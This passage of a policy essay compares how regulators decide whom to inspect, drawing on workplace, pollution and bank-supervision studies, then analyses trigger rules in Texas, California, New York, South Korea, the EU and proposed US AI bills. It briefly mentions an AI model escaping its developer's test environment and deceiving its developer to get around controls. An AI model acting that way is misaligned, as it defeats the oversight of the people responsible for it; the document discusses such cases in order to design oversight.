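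The effect was smaller in the analysis that the economists had committed to in advance. Arnold Ventures, which supported this analysis, describes it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Among 13,251 workplaces, those the software selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than the rest. About 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, which implies a reduction of 4%, or 0.8 injuries, per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

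Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the draw. Winning the draw therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.56 gives an effect of about 5%. This correction is rough because the later inspections had less time to reduce injuries. If each prevented injury is worth the same in both analyses, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $42,000, still about twelve times the $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA.

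Two other evaluations compared workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's primary list with those just below it. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found that an inspection cut one broad measure of injuries by 20%, but only in the first calendar year afterwards and mainly in manufacturing. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) used data from a single year, and Li and Singleton report that it found only a small, statistically insignificant effect. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but by an amount that depends on the industry and the method of measurement.

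Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had carried out the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Random draw from those with high rates two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Worst injury records over four years | 1.9 |
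| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from using four years of data instead of one. Conversable Economist gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode every twenty years and corrects it quickly. A list based on a single year could include that firm, but an inspector would find little left to fix. A firm with a poor four-year record is more likely to have a lasting problem.

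The more complicated formulas add little to this and are harder to explain to inspected companies. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, acknowledges that such "black box" methods raise concerns about transparency and fairness. The figures also come from simulations using past data. If OSHA adopted one of these rules, employers could learn what raised their chance of an inspection and change what they reported.

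### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections can achieve little when an agency doesn't choose their targets. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that doubled the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

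Duflo and colleagues concluded that the extra, randomly assigned visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose where to go, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

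The American studies do not contradict this, because both agencies chose at random only within a high-risk group. California drew from dangerous industries, and OSHA drew from workplaces with high injury rates. In Gujarat, the regulator already visited the worst plants often, and random selection mostly added visits to plants with less pollution to clean up.

The threefold advantage comes from a simulation and depends on what the regulator knew. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about each plant's pollution was still poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator starts with much less local knowledge than officials who have visited the same plants for years, so in its first years its judgement about where to look may be little better than a random choice.

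### When the examiners left

Bank supervisors return to the same institutions year after year, which makes their work a closer model for AI than one-off factory visits. An office move in 1983 showed what happens when these visits stop. The federal office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts.

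Thrifts traditionally lent money to people buying homes, but in 1980 and 1982 Congress let them make riskier property investments. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared thrifts in the affected district with others under the same federal rules. The office had moved to be near a better airport, so its loss of staff had little to do with any change in the local thrifts.

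In the 2018 version of their paper, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the thrifts' risky property investments rose by about 7 percentage points of assets, relative to thrifts elsewhere. Their 2017 version estimated an average rise of 3.5 to 5 points, with the gap passing 7 points by the end of 1985. By the mid-1980s, the average American thrift had tangible capital equal to less than 1% of its assets to absorb losses. If a tenth of an extra 7 points of risky investments had become worthless, the loss would have been 0.7% of assets, enough to use up most of that capital.

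Many of the thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Early in 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week wave of examinations. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking then stopped, and enforcement actions rose 76% above the previous year's level. More of the affected thrifts failed, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent ones.

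Falling oil prices in Texas in these years probably don't explain the result, because commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same pattern. The study's main limit is that it measures the near-total loss of oversight at a time when thrifts had new freedoms and little capital to lose, so it cannot show how much an agency gains by adding a tenth examiner to a team of nine.

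*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* suggests that extra attention helps even when banks already receive normal supervision. Top-ranked banks, which receive more supervisory attention, held less risky loans than similar banks but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Frontier developers also compete to release products quickly, and some of their riskiest choices, such as shortening a safety test, are easy to make when nobody will ask about them.

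### Complaint-led and directed cases

The Wage and Hour Division investigates complaints and also opens "directed" investigations into employers it chooses. As noted above, 80% of its complaint investigations found violations in fiscal 2008. Wage Hour Blog's *Wage and Hour Division's Latest Newsletter Confirms Its Aggressive Approach* reports a rate of 79% for 2015, but that figure covers all investigations, both complaint and directed.

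The two figures allow a rough estimate of how often investigators found violations in directed cases, where they chose their own targets. If they still found violations in 80% of complaint cases in 2015, the rate for directed cases would have been 76% if those made up a quarter of the total, or 78% if they made up half. If the complaint rate had risen to 85%, the directed rate would have been between 61% and 73%, which is still a majority.

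The rates also vary with the law and the method of counting. According to JD Supra's *WHD Collects Nearly $247 Million*, the division found no violation in 53% of its family-leave cases. Colorado's labour standards agency, DLSS, found violations in 28.9% of 8,642 wage claims it closed from 2019 onwards. Agencies screen complaints differently before they investigate, so differences in their rates may come from the screening.

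Finding violations in a high share of inspections is also a poor goal. Conversable Economist notes that the American tax authority often audits poor families who claim a tax credit, because computers can easily detect their errors. An agency that wanted revenue might instead audit ten people with incomes above $10 million. Nine audits might find nothing, but the tenth might recover $500,000. Similarly, an AI regulator would have had a good year if nine inspections found nothing and one uncovered a model's concealed escape from a test environment.

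How many directed investigations an agency carries out depends heavily on its priorities. JD Supra reports that the division completed 154 directed child labour investigations in the year it covers, down from 1,285 in fiscal 2007. Children seldom complain about their employers, so complaints would have left much of that gap unfilled.

### Four ways to choose

An agency can inspect in response to complaints, rank companies by a risk score, draw names at random, or visit everyone on a schedule. Most agencies combine these methods. OSHA made 35,820 federal inspections in fiscal 2015. It had planned 16,527 of them, complaints prompted 9,037, and most of the rest followed referrals, deaths or other events.

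| Rule | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | People can see the harm and dare to report it | Silent workplaces get no visits, and cases queue |
| Risk score | The agency has reliable data on past harm | Companies can improve the data instead of their conduct |
| Random draw | The agency knows little, or wants nobody to feel safe | Many visits go to companies with little to fix |
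| Schedule for everyone | There are few companies | Companies know when to prepare |

Agencies that rely on complaints can still be slow to act on them. GAO found in 2009 that the Wage and Hour Division's investigations often started months or years late. Workers can generally claim unpaid wages only for the past two years, so the delays cost them money. Officials also said they lacked the staff to investigate every complaint, so employers in some small cases could avoid paying by refusing.

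Risk scores reproduce errors in their data. Self-reported injury rates, for example, make an honest employer with complete records look worse than one that leaves injuries out. When OSHA chose workplaces by the previous year's self-reported rate, it often visited firms that were following the rules and missed grave dangers elsewhere, a University of Pennsylvania researcher argued in The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013).

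OSHA has tried to close this gap. Rules that the Department of Labor (2025) announced in May 2025 let OSHA select workplaces with high or rising injury rates, and also those that reported rates well below their industry's average or sent in no report. OSHA has also checked random samples of employers' survey answers against their injury logs, with large fines for inaccurate ones. Johnson and colleagues note that these audits found little misreporting, though the audits could not detect injuries that workers never mentioned to their employers.

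Even honestly reported data describe only harms that have already happened. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, warns that risk assessment handles predictable, measurable harms better than "unknown unknowns". He was writing about agencies that use AI in their own enforcement, but the warning applies equally to choosing which AI developers to inspect. No developer has a long record of catastrophic accidents that a regulator could use to calculate a risk score, and the regulator most wants to prevent the first such accident.

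A random draw avoids this problem because no company can lower its chance of selection. It works better when the agency first narrows the pool of candidates, as OSHA did. A written, neutral selection method also makes favouritism harder and can help an agency get a warrant if it needs one to enter a site.

Inspecting on a schedule covers companies with clean records too, but it is realistic only when there are few companies. Bank regulators rely on it. Kandrac and Schlusche cite a study of American banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining. The banks put off corrections under the lenient regulator and made them when the stricter one took over. Companies that know the schedule can time their compliance in the same way.

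### When the company is ready

Even a well-chosen inspection can fail if the company stages compliance, fixing what the inspector will see and returning to normal afterwards. Advance notice makes this easier, which is one reason OSHA did not warn workplaces on its target lists that a visit was coming. It did send letters telling employers with high injury rates how they compared with the national average, but employers could not tell from them whether or when an inspector would arrive.

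Predictable questions weaken inspections much as predictable dates do. If inspectors always ask for the same five documents, a company will keep those five in order. The thrift system shows how this box-ticking can become part of an agency's design. Thrift examiners and supervisors had separate jobs because the industry had lobbied against giving examiners much discretion. Examiners checked financial statements for technical compliance and could not judge what a loan was worth or ask for a correction. Supervisors could do both, but communication between the two groups was poor and sometimes hostile.

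When supervision lapsed, thrifts used accounting methods to overstate their capital. An examiner who checked only whether the reported ratio met the rule could have passed such a thrift. The supervisors who resigned in 1983 were the ones with the authority to ask what the reported ratio was based on.

### Inspecting an AI developer

There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so choosing which companies to inspect matters less than choosing which models, training runs and months of incident logs to examine at each one. A regulator could visit every developer at least once a year, using complaints and incident reports to choose some of what to examine and picking the rest at random on the day. The company would know that inspectors were coming but not what they would ask about.

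Having few companies to regulate also makes it harder for the regulator to measure its own effectiveness. The California study needed 818 firms to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries, and the federal analysis of 13,251 workplaces still left some doubt. A comparison among a dozen developers, with a handful of serious incidents a year, could not detect an effect of that size. The regulator would have to judge inspections by the problems they uncovered and whether the companies fixed them. It could use random checks to estimate what its other methods miss.

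An OSHA inspector can check a machine against a rule that requires a guard, and a pollution inspector can compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit. AI inspectors have few such rules. They can check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but a developer could then pass by writing an undemanding one. Inspectors who checked only for compliance with that policy would repeat the thrift examiners' mistake. AI inspectors need the authority to ask whether a test was good enough, as well as whether the developer ran it.

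A developer can change a model's settings in minutes, perhaps for the inspector's account alone, whereas a dirty plant takes far longer to rebuild. Inspectors who test a model should therefore check that they have the version that customers or employees use. They could compare the model's answers with those from an ordinary account that the company does not know belongs to the regulator. For models that only employees can use, they would need records of which version ran and when.

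Records give an AI inspector one advantage over a factory inspector, who sees only the machines as they are that day. If the law requires developers to keep logs for several years, an inspector can examine what happened long before the visit, even if the company cleaned up its laboratory the week before. This works only if the company cannot secretly edit the logs. Editing would be riskier if someone else, such as the company's cloud provider, also held a copy.

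Sampling also works well on records. Suppose a developer has 1,000 safety-test records and has altered ten to hide bad results. An inspector who checks 100 at random, and can recognise an altered record, has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. With 300 records, the chance is 97%. If the developer chooses which records to hand over, the chance may be zero.

Such inspections would cost far more than OSHA's $3,400 visits, partly because a review may take months. The possible losses are also larger. A $1 million inspection would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can yet measure a reduction that small, so a legislature that funds AI inspections will rely on evidence from workplaces, factories and thrifts.

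## Writing the trigger into an AI law

The AI laws now in force set different conditions for opening an inquiry. The Texas attorney general needs a complaint before using the state's AI law to demand documents. California and New York require developers to report their own incidents. South Korean officials may act on a suspicion, and the EU's AI Office can ask a model provider for information without a complaint or a suspicion. Several bills in Congress would give the government access to new models before release, but none appears to have passed as of early December 2026.

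### Texas requires a complaint

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of intentional acts, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces it, though state licensing agencies can add some sanctions, and individuals cannot sue under it.

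Section 552.102 tells the attorney general to set up an online form where consumers can complain. Under section 552.103, "if the attorney general receives a complaint" through that form, the office may send a civil investigative demand to find out whether anyone broke the law. This is a complaint-triggered power in its purest form. Once the office has a complaint, it may ask the reported company for:

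- the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- the categories of data it takes in and the outputs it produces
- the measures the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- the monitoring and safeguards in place after release
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation

Several of these items require only a "high-level description", but the last could cover internal test results. The Act's procedure for demands comes from section 15.10 of the state's business code, which is part of Texas antitrust law. Under that procedure, a company can ask a court to narrow or cancel a demand, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce one.

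A company that has broken the law then has 60 days to correct the violation and explain in writing how it did so. The attorney general cannot sue a company that does both. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

One objection to section 552.103 is that it doesn't cover harm that nobody has reported. This matters most for frontier developers, and other parts of the Act widen the gap. The Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context and expressly excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so the complaint form is arguably not meant for a laboratory employee reporting their own employer. The attorney general also can't seek penalties over a system the company has not deployed, so a dangerous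 event during testing would not be subject to penalties even if someone reported it.

Lawyers for companies object that the condition is too easy to meet. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the attorney general can act on a single complaint without showing reasonable suspicion. In their example, one Texan alleges that a language model censors speech. The complaint need not be sworn or verified, yet both the company that offers the model and the out-of-state company that developed it could receive demands for documents. They expect the law to subject many companies to review but few to punishment.

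Both objections are right, because the condition depends on whether someone has complained, not on whether there is evidence. Its effect depends on how many people can notice the harm. If a regulator can expect five complaints about a harm, it will almost certainly receive at least one. In the overpriced insurance example, where it could expect only one, the chance is still 63%. The low threshold therefore helps with diffuse harms. But if only ten engineers in another state know about an incident, the regulator can expect almost no complaints through a form for Texas consumers.

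Requiring a complaint also does little to restrain an attorney general who already has a company in mind. A well-known chatbot has millions of users, and one of them will probably complain about almost anything that reaches the news. But the Act does prevent the attorney general from writing to ten developers nobody has complained about and comparing their answers, as the FTC did with seven chatbot companies. For deceptive marketing, the attorney general can instead use the state's consumer protection law, which has its own power to demand documents and does not require a complaint.

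Legislators could answer both objections by amending one sentence to let the attorney general act on a complaint "or other information" that gives reason to believe a violation may have occurred. A news report, a referral from another agency or the office's own tests would then be enough, but an unsupported allegation would not. The amendment would still allow only for-cause inquiries, so routine inspections, which don't depend on suspicion of a particular developer, would need their own clause.

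### California and New York rely on the developer's report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, by default every three months.

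A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's 2025 law, as enacted, counts loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke out of its test environment and hurt nobody would not be reportable as a loss of control. It could still qualify if it had deceived its developer to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement, at least at first.

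Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from developers. A legislature that wants to learn about problems through complaints should at least require the office to read them.

SB 53 goes further for insiders. A developer may not punish or silence employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports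 of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 does not provide for inspections. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the Act does not let it demand the logs behind them. The attorney general, who alone can seek penalties, can issue investigative subpoenas under California's general law on state departments. California can therefore follow up without a complaint, but it has to compel documents with a power that legislators did not design for AI laboratories. Nobody has a duty to check whether a developer that reports nothing has anything to report.

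The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, which on its own is a weak incentive to report incidents. If the state would discover one in ten concealed incidents, the expected fine for hiding one is at most $100,000, too little to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue. Reputation and the threat of whistleblowers may matter more to such a company than the fine.

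New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same basic method with a shorter deadline: large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general enforces its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

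The amended RAISE Act also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department has long examined companies on its own initiative, but the Act does not appear to give it the power to examine AI developers in the same way. The Act also does not appear to add whistleblower protection like California's. However, New York's general labour law already protects private employees who disclose illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so employees there may face fewer gaps in protection than in California.

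In both states, the duty to report depends on the developer noticing an incident. A company that monitors its models closely will find and have to report more incidents than one that barely looks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier AI bill in 2026. Any state that adopts this approach will face the same problem.

### South Korea allows suspicion

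South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the government investigate without waiting for a complaint. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may open a fact-finding investigation after discovering or suspecting a violation of the Act's main duties, which cover transparency, safety and high-impact systems. The minister may also open one after receiving a report or complaint. Officials can demand documents and, if the investigation requires it, enter a company's offices to examine its records and facilities.

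This wording avoids the gap in the Texas law, since an official who reads about an incident or notices an unlabelled chatbot can investigate without waiting for a complaint. It doesn't allow routine inspections, because officials acting on their own initiative must at least suspect a violation. A complaint alone is also enough to start an investigation, so the Korean law is open to the same criticism as the Texas one about weak or malicious complaints.

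Fines under South Korea's Act cannot exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000, and they apply to a few specific failures, such as disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry has said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year, and that during that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The Act grants broader power to enter a developer's premises than any other law described here, but a foreign developer could treat the fine as a trivial cost.

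### The EU's range of triggers

The AI Office's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Articles 89 to 93 of the AI Act offer several ways to start an investigation. Under Article 89, the AI Office may monitor whether providers comply without needing a trigger. The article also gives downstream providers, meaning companies that build someone else's model into their products, the right to complain. They must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the rule they think the model's provider has broken. These companies are better informed than ordinary users because they see how a model behaves across many customers and receive technical documents about it. But their business also depends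 on the model's provider, which may discourage them from complaining.

Individuals have a weaker route. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a violation of the Act. Employees can use a whistleblower channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act since August 2026.

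Article 90 also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a qualified alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then use its other powers to investigate. Panel members can recognise dangers that users would miss, and they have no product to defend. They may still lack access to what happens inside the laboratory, but they can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if they need it for their work.

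Providers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" under Article 55. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to send a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Unlike California's definition, the cybersecurity category includes breaches that hurt no one.

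#### From a question to an evaluation

The conditions become stricter as the tools become more intrusive. Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but the Commission need not suspect a violation. It can send the same questions to every provider, much as the FTC does with Section 6(b) orders. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) recommended doing this with all signatories of the Code, so that the Office would find gaps early and not seem to be waiting for something to go wrong.

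Evaluating a model under Article 92 is harder to justify. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states. It may then evaluate a model in one of two situations:

1. It wants to check the provider's compliance, and the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient.
2. It wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the riskiest models, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

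The phrase "in particular" means that an alert from the panel is the expected reason for an evaluation but not a necessary one. If the AI Office learned of a dangerous model from a newspaper, it could evaluate the model without waiting for the panel. It may appoint outside experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

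The Office can begin with an informal conversation at almost every stage. Wilson Sonsini reports that it has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, and its early use of the formal powers is part of the history of the 2026 incidents. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories of the Code greater trust and warn other companies, of which Meta is the most prominent, to expect more requests for information. This simple form of risk-based selection assumes that companies that refuse to sign are riskier, which may be unfair to a careful company that dislikes the Code and too lenient toward a careless one that signed it.

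#### What a refusal costs

Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for any provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, denies access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a corrective measure. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but Article 101 has no lower maximum. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99, which covers false information that companies give to national authorities.

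For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine for refusing access is €300 million, or 3% of turnover, whereas a 1% ceiling would make it €100 million. The fixed amount of €15 million matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for the underlying violation, so a company that expects the maximum fine for what an evaluation would reveal gains nothing by refusing. Under the lower ceiling, it could have paid less by hiding the evidence.

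#### Whether officials can visit

The AI Act gives the Commission deep access to the model itself, but Articles 89 to 93 do not let it inspect the premises where the model was developed. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does let the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, examine their records and ask staff to explain how their algorithms work.

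The AI Office may have an indirect way to carry out unannounced on-site inspections. Article 75 gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a developer's own chatbot, and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance includes these inspections among those powers. Christoph notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in 2025, would make the Office the only authority for such systems. An inspection would have to concern the chatbot and not the model alone, so it would be a doubtful way to investigate something that happened during training.

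Article 2 of the AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, although the provider must assess and reduce the risks of models it does put on the market. Legislators concerned about incidents inside laboratories should check the law's scope as closely as its trigger, because a power to inspect without a complaint does not help with a model the law does not cover.

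### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed at least seven plans for frontier AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most would give the government something to examine without a complaint, by requiring either tests before release or reports and audits. The plans differ on who would do the examining and how much power that body should have.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan followed with a revised version in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

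The bill borrows much of California's structure but changes its most important definition, that of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights would count as one even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it happened.

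The bill also relies on outside examiners, in two layers:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who examines them | An independent auditor, every year | The auditor, and a verifier with a federal licence that reports at least every six months |
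| The main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough? |

The licensed verifier could answer the question that thrift examiners in the 1980s had no authority to ask. It would have unredacted access to records, systems and staff, and would cover models that the company uses only internally. Its reports would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not edit a bad result before officials saw it.

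The developer would still choose and pay its auditor and its verifier. The bill forbids financial interests between auditor and developer and any link between the auditor's payment and the result, but an auditor or verifier that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The bill is also unclear about how much of the annual audit officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted report on request, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

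A developer that broke the reporting rules would face up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Hiding an incident for a year could cost $365 million. Even if the government discovered only one hidden incident in ten, the expected cost could reach $36.5 million, compared with an expected $100,000 under California's single maximum fine. Daily penalties increase the longer a developer hides an incident, and a legislator can add them in one line.

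Supporters presented the bill as a way to reduce secrecy. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that one of the country's most advanced systems had just escaped its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft but, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, praised the new auditing provisions and the narrower limits on state law.

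Business critics disliked the audits, and one told Roll Call that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The risk is real, since an auditor with full access could leak or steal valuable information. The July bill lets developers impose security rules on examiners, including reviews on company premises and limits on taking notes. These rules also slow the audit, and the verifier must list in its report any material limit on its access.

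Safety advocates worried instead about whistleblower protection. The LessWrong commentary notes that the bill would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but contains no such protection of its own. If courts read the displacement as including California's rules on employees, the federal law would give officials better reports from companies but remove a protection for the people most able to show that a report was false.

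#### The AI Safety Board

Democratic Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Incident reporting would have been voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

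By late September, after several developers had disclosed incidents, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii proposed a stronger version. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

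The 45-day rule triggers a routine inspection before each model release. It needs no complaint, treats all developers alike, and gives the board time to find a danger before the public is exposed to it. But the inspection starts late for harms inside the company, whose staff may have used the model for months by then. The rule would also keep the board busy. If a developer released a new model every 60 days, the board would be testing one of its models three-quarters of the time. The ordinary 30-day limit for incidents is twice as long as California's.

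On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, warned against acting hastily, and described AI as a race with China.

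Schatz argued that companies approaching the largest share sales in history would not put safety ahead of shareholder value. The same day, the White House released a voluntary accord with technology executives, but supporters of the bill could not accept it as a substitute for mandatory standards.

Schatz's argument supports mandatory tests, while Cruz's is mainly about who decides what happens after a test. A legislature could let officials examine every model but require a court's approval before they block one. This would leave the trigger for inquiries as wide as Warner wanted while limiting the power that worried Cruz. The FTC's history suggests this is also politically safer, since Congress left the agency's power to start investigations nearly intact in 1980.

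#### Other bills and what became of them

Cruz was working on his own bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people involved thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. But the senators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz was still working on the bill at the end of the month.

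Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a testing bill a year earlier. The bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate the most advanced systems, and companies that refuse would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026, Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

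Another bipartisan group of senators, including Schatz, proposed that the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). This could be the quickest way to combine developers' reports with self-initiated inquiries, because the FTC can already issue civil investigative demands and Section 6(b) orders. But the arrangement would also have the FTC's weaknesses, including its dependence on what its current leaders want to study.

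The most ambitious bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

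Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent senators a letter on 16 September setting out their minimum demands. They wanted binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal law that states could add to. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They described whistleblower protection as worth attention but left it out of the minimum, which is surprising because they cited several whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act.

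### The regimes compared

| Regime | What lets officials act | Main tools | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A complaint through the state's online form | Civil investigative demand | $200,000 per incurable violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| California, SB 53 | A developer's incident report or risk summary; the attorney general can also start alone under general state law | Review of reports; general subpoenas; no inspection power | $1 million per violation |
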